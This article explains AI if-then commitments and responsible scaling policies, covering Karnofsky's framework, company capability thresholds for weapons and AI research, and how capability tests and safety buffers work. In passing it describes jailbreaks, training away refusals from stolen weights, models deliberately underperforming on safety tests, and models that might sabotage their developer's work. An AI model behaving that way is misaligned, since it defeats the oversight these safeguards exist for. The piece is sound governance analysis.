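# If-then commitments: stating in advance which AI capabilities require which safeguards, and when to pause

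## What an if-then commitment is and where the idea came from

An if-then commitment is a promise, or a legal rule, that ties the precautions around an artificial intelligence (AI) model to what the model can do. If the model has a named dangerous capability, its developer must have named safeguards in place, or wait until they are ready. These commitments apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and address very large-scale harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Most so far are voluntary, and companies make them in frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies on catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks.

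The fullest statement of the idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before moving to the AI company Anthropic. In September 2024 Karnofsky published *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper describes commitments of the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y ..." If needed, the developer will delay deployment (letting people use the model) or development (training it further, or training its successors) so that the mitigations are ready in time.

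### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky worked through the example of a model that could guide a novice in making a weapon of mass destruction. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to. But an expert might be able to coach a beginner remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. A model that could do the same would make that coaching available to every user.

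The "if" part names this ability, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire capability. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. With a vaguer phrase like "dangerous knowledge of biology," a developer and a critic could interpret the same test result in opposite ways.

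A test of whether a model has the capability is called a capability evaluation. The most direct test would have novices build and release a weapon, so nobody can run it. Evaluators mostly set easier tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that does badly on those could hardly guide someone through building and releasing a weapon. A poor score is therefore reassuring, but a good score leaves it unclear whether the model has the capability. For this reason, a commitment can include a buffer, which requires the developer to put the safeguards in place when tests show the model is getting near the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it.

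The "then" part names the safeguards. In the example there are two, and each answers a particular weakness of current models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, a trick known as a jailbreak. So the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would make a determined user reliably fail to extract the advice. The other weakness lies in the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds a copy of them can run the model privately and train the refusals away, however well the refusals worked before. So the developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. (Publishing the weights, as some companies do, would defeat this safeguard outright.)

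Under Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot manage these safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development once warning signs appear. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which discussed nearly the same example earlier, is more helpful for drafting such a clause because it sets a different restriction for each missing safeguard. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must keep the model from all users, including its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and train no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. The difference matters commercially because holding back one product costs a company much less than halting the research that leads to the next one.

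A developer whose models are nowhere near the tripwire only has to run the tests. Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments for dangers that would come as a small number of discrete catastrophes and that precautions can prevent. Harms that build up through many small incidents are hard to specify in advance, and he thinks people may handle them better by reacting as they notice them.

### From responsible scaling to if-then commitments

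The idea took shape in 2023 as "responsible scaling policies", or RSPs, where "scaling" means making models more capable by any method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, was advising companies on these policies. It defined an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. METR said a good policy should cover five things: the capabilities that mark the limit, the protections, the evaluations, the response if protections lag behind (including readiness to pause), and some way for outsiders to check whether the company is keeping its promises. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and METR's Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

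Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared. Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of safeguards required for models with a certain degree of capability. The company placed its models at the time at ASL-2. The weapons example belongs at ASL-3, the level for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define the warning signs for it before training any ASL-3 model.

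OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk. A model was rated High if it would let someone with an introductory biology course create a biological or chemical threat, and Critical if it would let anyone create a known one. OpenAI scored each model before and after applying safeguards. Only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards could be released to users, and only those that scored High or below could be developed further.

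Google DeepMind came third, with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). It presented Critical Capability Levels, the company's term for tripwire capabilities, and "early warning evaluations" meant to alert the company before a model reached one. The "then" part of the commitment was looser than in the earlier frameworks. As Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie paper, Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but didn't specify which capabilities required which, leaving the company to decide case by case. By the time he wrote, sixteen companies had announced that they would set up broadly similar frameworks before an international AI summit in France in early 2025.

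By September 2024 there were several such policies, with different vocabularies and no common name. Karnofsky's paper called them "if-then commitments" and set out their shared structure independently of any single company's commercial or legal concerns. He did not invent the phrase. In October 2023, the policy paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called on major AI companies to promptly lay out "if-then" commitments as a stopgap until regulation was complete, and to submit them to independent scrutiny.

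Karnofsky had been advising Anthropic on its policy, and in January 2025 he joined the company full-time with that policy as his main job. He then led the revision published in February 2026, according to both him and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI. The revision removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, and it is the best-known retreat from an if-then commitment. Karnofsky had done the most to explain such commitments to the public, but by the time he gave his later account of their purpose, he also had a policy to defend.

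### Why a condition could win agreement where a pause could not

In 2023 many people worried about AI wanted a simpler policy, an immediate stop to building more powerful models. Karnofsky had much sympathy for this. In his October 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on the current path. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause, backed by regulation and by limits on producing specialised chips as well as on training.

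But it was not up to him, and most of the people whose consent mattered did not share his estimate. Some thought the danger was distant or ridiculous. Others thought it was real but manageable, and that work on more capable models would help manage it. Others cared most about the United States staying ahead of other countries. None of these groups would agree to an immediate halt, but Karnofsky argued that all of them could accept that certain findings would justify one.

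The two camps can support the same commitment because they expect different things from it. Someone who thinks a weapons-capable model is a year away expects it to bring strong safeguards within the year, while someone who thinks such a model is decades off, or impossible, expects only some routine testing. They don't need to agree on who is right, since they will find out as models develop. METR made the same case, writing that development would halt when danger appeared and continue when it did not, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" That condition is the argument's weak point, because if a test can't distinguish the two situations, the camps are left with their original disagreement.

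Karnofsky also worried that a campaign for an immediate pause might win something worse than what it asked for. He could imagine a ban in some countries that sent researchers to others, or a ban on large training runs that let chips and techniques accumulate, so that progress came in a rush when the ban ended. Another essay of the time, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that calls for a pause were vague, whereas responsible scaling policies were a concrete proposal that needed support right then.

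The obvious objection is that if-then commitments postponed a slowdown that was already due. Everyone on Karnofsky's list of people to win over was less worried than he was. For people at least as worried, the compromise meant that companies would keep building more powerful models until a test came back positive, and his own premises made that hard to accept. He had written that even models slightly bigger than those of 2023 added a nontrivial amount of risk, because thieves might take the weights and later techniques might make the stolen model more dangerous. One reader who replied to the essay cited surveys suggesting that the public would support a strongly enforced global pause, which would mean that the compromise made needless concessions to industry insiders. Another found Karnofsky's view of the danger very close to their own and wondered how far his conflicts of interest explained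 why he reached a different conclusion. He had disclosed at the top of the essay that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky answered that people can agree on some conditions for a pause without agreeing that they are the only ones, and that once people accept that a pause needs preparation, they can revise the conditions. METR amended its page a month after publication because readers had worried that it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. METR added that it did not intend a substitute for regulation either.

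The dispute was more about politics than about the danger, and later events give some evidence about it. Anthropic (2026) conceded that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that its capability thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk it had hoped for. That counts against conditional commitments as a way to get a binding stop. It doesn't show that a public demand to halt everything would have done better, since that would have needed more of the political will that was missing.

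### What the commitments were meant to achieve

In a February 2026 post on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky named three purposes of if-then commitments. One was to make companies build safeguards in time. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain protections will work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. He believes this happened at Anthropic. Making models resist jailbreaks on weapons-related requests required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He is unsure whether that goal deserved all the effort it received. This is an insider's judgement of his own project, but it is specific, and Anthropic also counts the filters it developed to block weapons-related content among the policy's successes.

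He also wanted a testbed for regulation, in which companies would try out evaluations and safeguards, learn which were practical, and so make it easier for governments to require them. He hoped the voluntary practices would set a minimum for the law if political will was strong, though they might be the best available if it was weak. Finally, he wanted to create common knowledge by having companies connect what their models could do to particular ways of causing harm, and publish enough for others to see whether the models were becoming dangerous.

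When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, it also hoped that competition would encourage safety work. If every leading laboratory adopted the same standard, a company would have to solve the safety problems before moving on to more powerful models, so the rivalry that usually pushes companies to cut corners would push them to solve those problems instead. Anthropic called this a "race to the top".

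Karnofsky stresses that none of his three purposes needs an unbreakable promise. Embarrassment can motivate a company that keeps the right to change its mind, and a regulator can copy a voluntary practice. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was "not a core goal". He thought a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat because of such policies, but says this was never a major part of the hope. Even so, the 2023 documents featured the pause prominently. METR listed readiness to pause among the components of a good policy, and Anthropic printed its own commitment to pause in bold type.

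## Choosing the capability that triggers the safeguards

Anyone drafting an if-then commitment has to choose the tripwire capabilities early, because the tests and safeguards both depend on them. The companies that published the first frameworks gave little explanation of how they had chosen their tripwires. Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply the reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He consulted company staff, people at the US and UK AI safety institutes, and subject experts, made rough estimates of the damage each threat could do, and proposed six candidates. Nobody had yet published an in-depth study of any of these threats, and he offered the list to start a debate about where the tripwires should be.

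### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky set five conditions for choosing a capability. First, a model with the capability could plausibly add to the risks society already faces if it were widely available without special safeguards. Second, the possible damage should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Third, the safeguards should be difficult, because a developer can adopt cheap and quick ones as soon as a risk seems plausible at all, without any tripwire. Fourth, the capability should be described precisely enough for someone to design the hardest realistic test of it, which he calls a limit eval. Fifth, the capability might arrive fairly soon. To judge this, he mostly imagined an AI that had the skills of a human expert working remotely and that anyone could copy and run at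 scale.

The damage condition rules out many capabilities that sound dangerous. For example, a model that was very good at fraud could do a lot of harm at first, but banks would notice the early cases and spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI. Karnofsky thinks such a response could greatly reduce the threat before the losses became catastrophic.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar list. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable and severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is higher than Karnofsky's. The NotPetya cyberattack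 of 2017 cost an estimated $10 billion, so a substantial chance of something slightly worse would meet his condition but fall far short of OpenAI's financial threshold.

### Six candidates

Karnofsky's candidates cover weapons, hacking, persuasion and AI research.

| Tripwire capability | Harm it stands for |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could carry out a catastrophic attack with a known type of weapon |
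| Raising several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | More states could secretly develop advanced weapons, with a greater risk of war or accidental release |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Coordinated attacks on power and water systems, and theft of state secrets or AI model weights |
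| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | More serious attacks than defenders can keep up with |
| Greatly increasing the effect of professional persuasion per dollar spent | Distorted elections, and an easier route from wealth to political power |
| Automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up | New dangers arriving before the safeguards, and one company or country suddenly pulling ahead |

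The argument that an AI capability could cause great damage is strongest for weapons, because Covid-19 shows how much harm a pandemic can do, and an engineered pathogen could be worse. The argument is weaker for hacking. Damage from major cyberattacks has reached tens of billions of dollars in some years, but many years have had none, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Karnofsky says further analysis might show that these risks don't justify heavy investment in safeguards.

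Persuasion poses a different problem because the right response is unclear. Researchers can measure the capability quite well, for instance by comparing the cost of changing one vote through AI conversations with the cost through television advertising. But if responsible companies forbid political persuasion, only people who break the rules or steal a model benefit from it. Karnofsky suggests that the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model for persuasion, which is the reverse of a normal safeguard. Neither OpenAI's three tracked categories nor Anthropic's current thresholds include persuasion, although OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

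AI research is on the list mainly because models that can do it could help models gain the other five capabilities faster than anyone could prepare for them. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top research teams had at most a few hundred people each. If a model could do their work, a company might in effect add hundreds of thousands of researchers. The ability to do AI research may also be an early sign that models can do research in other fields, since companies are especially likely to train for it and AI experiments give results quickly.

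### What the words in a definition do

The exact words and numbers in a tripwire matter a great deal, as the weapons example in the September 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper shows. Its tripwire is advice that gives a college-educated novice with $50,000 and six months a more than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a "catastrophically damaging" weapon.

The description of the person determines how much the model has to contribute. A microbiologist needs less help than a history graduate, so a weaker model would meet a definition that named a microbiologist. A larger budget or a longer deadline would also let a weaker model meet the definition, because the user could try more times. The phrase "producing and releasing" makes the definition harder to meet, because it excludes a model that could guide someone through production but not release.

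The 10 percent figure is the easiest part to change. If novices would succeed 4 percent of the time with a model's help, the developer would need strong safeguards under a 1 percent tripwire but not under a 10 percent one. A sensible figure depends partly on how many people would try. If ten people made independent attempts, each with a 9 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. With a 1 percent chance each, it would be about 10 percent. So a drafter who expects even ten serious attempts has reason to set the tripwire well below 10 percent.

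The definition also doesn't include a comparison with what the person could do without the model. Karnofsky adds that comparison only at the testing stage, where a control group works without AI. A drafter can put the comparison in the definition, but should then tie it to what was available on a fixed date. If evaluators instead compare each new model with whatever else is available at the time, including rival models, the danger can keep rising even though no single model adds much to it.

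The most important term Karnofsky leaves undefined is "catastrophically". He says he has not set a level of damage, and offers Covid-19 as one reference point, with an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024 and 7 to 13 million excess deaths. That lost output is more than a thousand times the $10 billion threshold for a threat in his later sketch. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition but tiny compared with a pandemic. Two people could therefore accept every number in the example and still disagree about whether a model that helps with nerve agents has crossed the tripwire.

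### How the companies word their thresholds

Companies' thresholds cover similar dangers but are worded differently. The table summarises OpenAI's thresholds of April 2025 and those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's may soon change, since the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

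| Threshold | Chemical and biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological one with no human involvement | Works as a "superhuman" research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
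| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon; a separate threshold covers new weapons | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles because of automation |

Neither company gives a budget, a deadline or a probability of success for the novice weapon-maker, and their definitions depend instead on the words "meaningful" and "significantly." Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, since revised, had the same weakness. One of its Critical Capability Levels covered a model that significantly enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats, raising their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means." The framework set no date for those other means, so they could include a competitor's model, a problem OpenAI avoids by comparing with 2021.

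Karnofsky thinks vague wording is workable while models fail easy tests, because such models are far from the threshold under almost any interpretation. Once models pass those tests, developers have much more room to interpret the wording, and critics say they will do so in their own favour.

Anthropic is more exact about new weapons. Under its May 2026 wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for a leading specialist whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes would otherwise have to recruit. There are perhaps hundreds of such specialists in the world. The weapons must have consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published that February, required only that a model significantly help such a team, but with weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. The May revision raised the required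 level of help and lowered the required level of harm, so it's hard to say whether the threshold became stricter overall.

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI calls the fivefold measure a lagging indicator. If a company waited for three months of progress at that speed before acting, it would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's leading indicator, the superhuman research scientist, could give earlier warning, but the company does not define it precisely. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models already exceed humans at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI should say what more a model would have to do to meet this indicator.

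### How Anthropic's AI research threshold changed

Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold several times since introducing it in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the lower threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

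The February 2026 revision no longer used the ability to replace an entry-level researcher as a threshold. The threshold now applies once a model can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could replace junior staff without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold under the 2025 policy, but would not cross this one. The change also removed some obligations. At the entry-level threshold, Anthropic had promised ASL-3 security and a written argument that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The revision moved the concern about misaligned goals to a separate threshold, which applies when a company relies heavily on models that could plausibly sabotage its work. Because that threshold depends partly on how people use a model, it can apply before the model can replace anyone.

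Replacing an entry-level researcher is an easy threshold to picture, and a company can compare a model with the people it hires. But replacing junior staff may not speed up research much if other work holds it back. Doubling the pace of progress is closer to the danger Karnofsky described, in which models improve faster than people can prepare. It is harder to measure, though, and many models and tools can produce it together, so there may be no single model to test or withhold.

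Anthropic revised the threshold again in April and July 2026. Under the July version, a doubling means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, training runs become three times larger and methods three times more efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Because the gains multiply, two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a company would need an 81-fold gain in one year to reach the threshold. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

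These conditions settle a case that the earlier wording left unclear. Suppose AI tools keep progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though AI would be doing much of the work, because the overall pace had not risen. The company said it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

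Within months, people disagreed about whether the company had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from unpublished figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. It also reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had crossed it.

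On November 10 Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It could do this because the July wording applies when the company observes "or expect[s]" a doubling. That wording lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which is useful when evidence arrives late, but it also makes the decision depend on forecasts. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

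### Triggers based on risk, computing power or earlier abilities

A commitment could name a level of risk instead of a capability, since a capability matters because of the harm it might lead to. The sixteen companies that promised frameworks in 2024 took this approach, agreeing to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless they took adequate measures. A developer might promise, for example, to keep the yearly chance of its models contributing to a mass-casualty attack below a stated figure.

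A risk threshold has the advantage of taking account of defences outside the company. Karnofsky notes that strong enough controls on the materials and tools for making weapons, such as DNA synthesis, might keep the danger low even if a model could give expert advice. A capability threshold would still require expensive safeguards. But a risk threshold needs an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and there are no statistics on catastrophes caused by models that don't exist yet. Careful analysts could reach very different figures, and a company eager to release its model would have a reason to prefer the lower ones. It seems better to use rough risk estimates to choose the capability, as Karnofsky did with his dollar figures, and then let the capability trigger the safeguards. Anthropic has kept capability thresholds, but it now also publishes a report every three to six months that assesses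 the overall risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to measure than capabilities. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a compute threshold can apply before a dangerous model exists, and nobody has to interpret a test result. But a given amount of compute produces better models as methods improve. If methods became three times more efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model trained two years later would match one that needed nine times as much compute at the start, and a fixed threshold would miss it. OpenAI also noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before.

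For these reasons, compute is better suited to deciding when to test. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic fully tested a model when it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested model. Effective compute also counts improvements in methods. Anthropic also tested after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques, which can make a model more capable without a large new training run.

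Developers can also set the trigger at an earlier ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed in February 2025 that developers track "precursory" capabilities, which a model would need before reaching a dangerous one. For instance, a model that can't diagnose a failed laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon. Earlier abilities are often easier and safer to test, and they give the developer more time to prepare. For AI research, Anthropic's 2025 policy set such a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. When a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place, and would start testing for the full thresholds.

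Using precursory capabilities as triggers causes more false alarms. A model may have one necessary ability and still lack the others, and a developer that adopts strong safeguards too early may start to distrust its own triggers. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it had decided that the ability, at the level first set, did not require ASL-3 protection. That may well have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell such a correction from a company relaxing a rule that has become inconvenient. Precursory capabilities therefore work best as triggers when the response is modest, such as more testing or faster preparation.

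### Risks without a tripwire

Some harms build up gradually, so no single new capability marks an obvious point at which safeguards should begin. For example, chatbots could make people more dependent or public debate less honest over millions of conversations. OpenAI's criteria leave out such harms if people can still remedy them. Gradual harms need policies that respond to damage as it appears, such as consumer protection or regular monitoring.

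Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, and Karnofsky accepts that they could be more important than the ones on his list. Some safeguards would still help. Keeping model weights secure, for example, protects against almost any misuse that depends on stealing a model. A tripwire for AI research also gives some protection, because a sudden acceleration is a reason to prepare for many dangers, including unfamiliar ones. But neither would help much if an ordinary, widely available model turned out to have a harmful use that nobody had tested for.

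Companies also keep lists of capabilities that worry them but have no firm threshold yet. OpenAI's list includes the abilities to perform worse on purpose during safety tests and to carry out long tasks without human direction. In 2025 Anthropic added cyber operations to its own list, promising to study the risk and decide later what safeguards it needed. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. It had never rated a model at that level before. Anthropic's July 2026 table of thresholds still had no entry for cyber operations.

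## Testing whether a model has reached the trigger

A tripwire is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. For the weapons example, Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes several possible tests, from an ideal experiment that nobody can run to the simple question sets that companies used most when he wrote.

### From the ideal experiment to question sets

The ideal experiment would recruit people who fit the tripwire's description and have them try to make and release a particular weapon. Everyone would get basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and half would also get the model. If the people with the model often succeeded and the others rarely did, the model would have the tripwire capability. If both groups often succeeded, the danger would be real, but the model would add little to it.

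If everyone using the model failed, that would be good evidence that it lacked the capability, provided the trial had enough participants. Suppose a model gives each novice exactly a 10 percent chance of success, the figure in Karnofsky's example. In a trial with ten novices, all ten would fail about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the evaluators would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The trial would need at least 29 novices to bring that risk below 5 percent.

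The closest practical test is a laboratory trial with harmless materials. Participants attempt tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon, for instance with a pathogen that does not spread among humans. Success shows that novices with the model can do those steps, but not that they could also get the materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project. Failure is more informative, since people who can't do the individual steps can't complete the project. But participants may also fail because the trial was too short or they hadn't learned to use the model well.

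Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI. One group of novices exchanges messages with the expert, while a control group works without that help. This tests the theory behind the tripwire, though it provides no evidence about any existing model. If novices fail even with an expert advising them, a model that merely matches the expert may not be very dangerous, and the developer may be about to adopt safeguards it doesn't need. If they succeed, remote advice is enough, and a model that gives equally good advice should count as having the capability. The conversations also show where novices get stuck, and evaluators can turn those moments into quick tests, for example by giving a model a participant's photograph of a failed step and asking what went wrong.

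Question sets are much cheaper. Evaluators ask a model about biology or chemistry, or compare how well people answer with and without its help. A poor score is reassuring because answering the questions is easier than coaching a beginner through the work. A good score doesn't show whether a beginner could describe a problem to the model accurately, carry out its advice by hand and recover from mistakes.

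By 2026 this kind of reassurance was mostly no longer available. In an account published by METR (2026), a researcher who had helped run a large laboratory trial recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent on a set of virology questions, compared with 22 percent for human experts, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The leading models also match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills. In a related experiment, a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA using a procedure that an OpenAI model wrote and ran.

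Companies have added a weapons-planning test that falls between question sets and laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Writing a plan is closer to what an attacker would need to do than answering a quiz, but a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

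The choice of control group also changes what such a trial measures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared Beam with a rival's model, Kimi K3. The company wanted to estimate the marginal risk of releasing Beam, meaning the risk beyond what other developers' models already create. Participants had five hours, and Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant. Even a large trial of this design might find no difference between two dangerous models.

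### Two ways to misread a score

A model may do badly on a test because the evaluators did not elicit its best performance. Elicitation can depend on the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and any extra training. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, the model did worse on some biological design tests than the older Claude 2.1. The company suspected that it had under-elicited the newer model, since there was little reason to expect a generally stronger model to do worse.

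The usual remedy is to give skilled researchers time and resources to raise the model's score. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for the misuse in question. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and someone who stole its weights could train it not to refuse. *ABC-Bench* therefore leaves refused tasks out of its analysis instead of counting them as failures.

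Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with an ability when it has only memorised the answers. Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test's questions or close copies of them, a model can score well and then fail at a slightly different problem. For this reason, test designers often try to keep their questions and solutions off the public web. They can also write new versions of the questions and check whether the model does as well on them.

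A test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, unless memorisation has inflated it. Someone may later get more out of the model than the evaluators did, with a better prompt, better tools or further training, and the score doesn't show how much more. Anthropic's first policy conceded that it was not yet possible "to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". So a developer can honestly report that it tried hard and the model did not succeed, but not that the model cannot do the task. The difference matters most for published or stolen weights, because the developer can't add safeguards to those copies when a better method appears.

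### How early the safeguards have to start

A buffer allows for delay and for abilities that the tests missed. How large it should be depends on how often a company tests, how long it needs to build the safeguards and how fast its models improve.

Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, its models reach the edge of the buffer the day after a test. The company finds out at the next test, three months later, and then needs six more months to build the safeguards, so the buffer has to cover nine months of progress. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, nine months of progress is 14 × 9/12, or 10.5 points. The company should therefore start on the safeguards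 when its models are about 10.5 points short of the level where it expects the tripwire capability. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would have to be 21 points.

A company could shrink the buffer by building the safeguards in advance. If it only had to switch them on, the buffer would only need to cover the three months between tests, or 3.5 points. If it waited for the results of an eight-month laboratory trial before it started building, the buffer would grow to nearly 20 points.

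However, a general index measures the dangerous capability only indirectly. Nobody knows at what score a model could help someone make a weapon. A model could also gain little on the index while improving a lot at virology, perhaps because its developer trained it on more biology. A drafter can use the index as a rough guide to the pace of progress, but should base the trigger on tests of the specific capability.

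Anthropic's 2023 policy measured its buffer in effective compute. The company would test at every fourfold increase, and aimed to have the tests trigger safeguards while a model was still a sixfold increase below the level that worried it. If a model just misses the trigger on one test, its effective compute will have grown fourfold by the next, leaving a further increase of 1.5 times (6/4) before the dangerous level. Anthropic intended this margin to let training continue while evaluators did their work. In its later illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months, and the remaining margin lasts a little over two months, which is enough for quick tests but not for a large laboratory trial.

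Anthropic did not intend this buffer to leave time for building safeguards. If they weren't ready when a test came back positive, it planned to pause training and deployment of the model until they were. The nine-month buffer in the example is meant to make such a pause unnecessary. Anyone who weakens the pause clause in a commitment should therefore lengthen the buffer, or the model may become dangerous before the safeguards are ready.

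The other early frameworks were less specific about their margins. OpenAI promised more frequent tests, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind promised "an adequate safety buffer" but didn't give its size in that passage.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on weapons-related content and stronger protection for the weights. It had not established that the model needed them, but its policy required them unless it had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold. Anthropic announced that clearly ruling out the risks was no longer possible "in the way it was for every previous model". It could still rule them out for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it released under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

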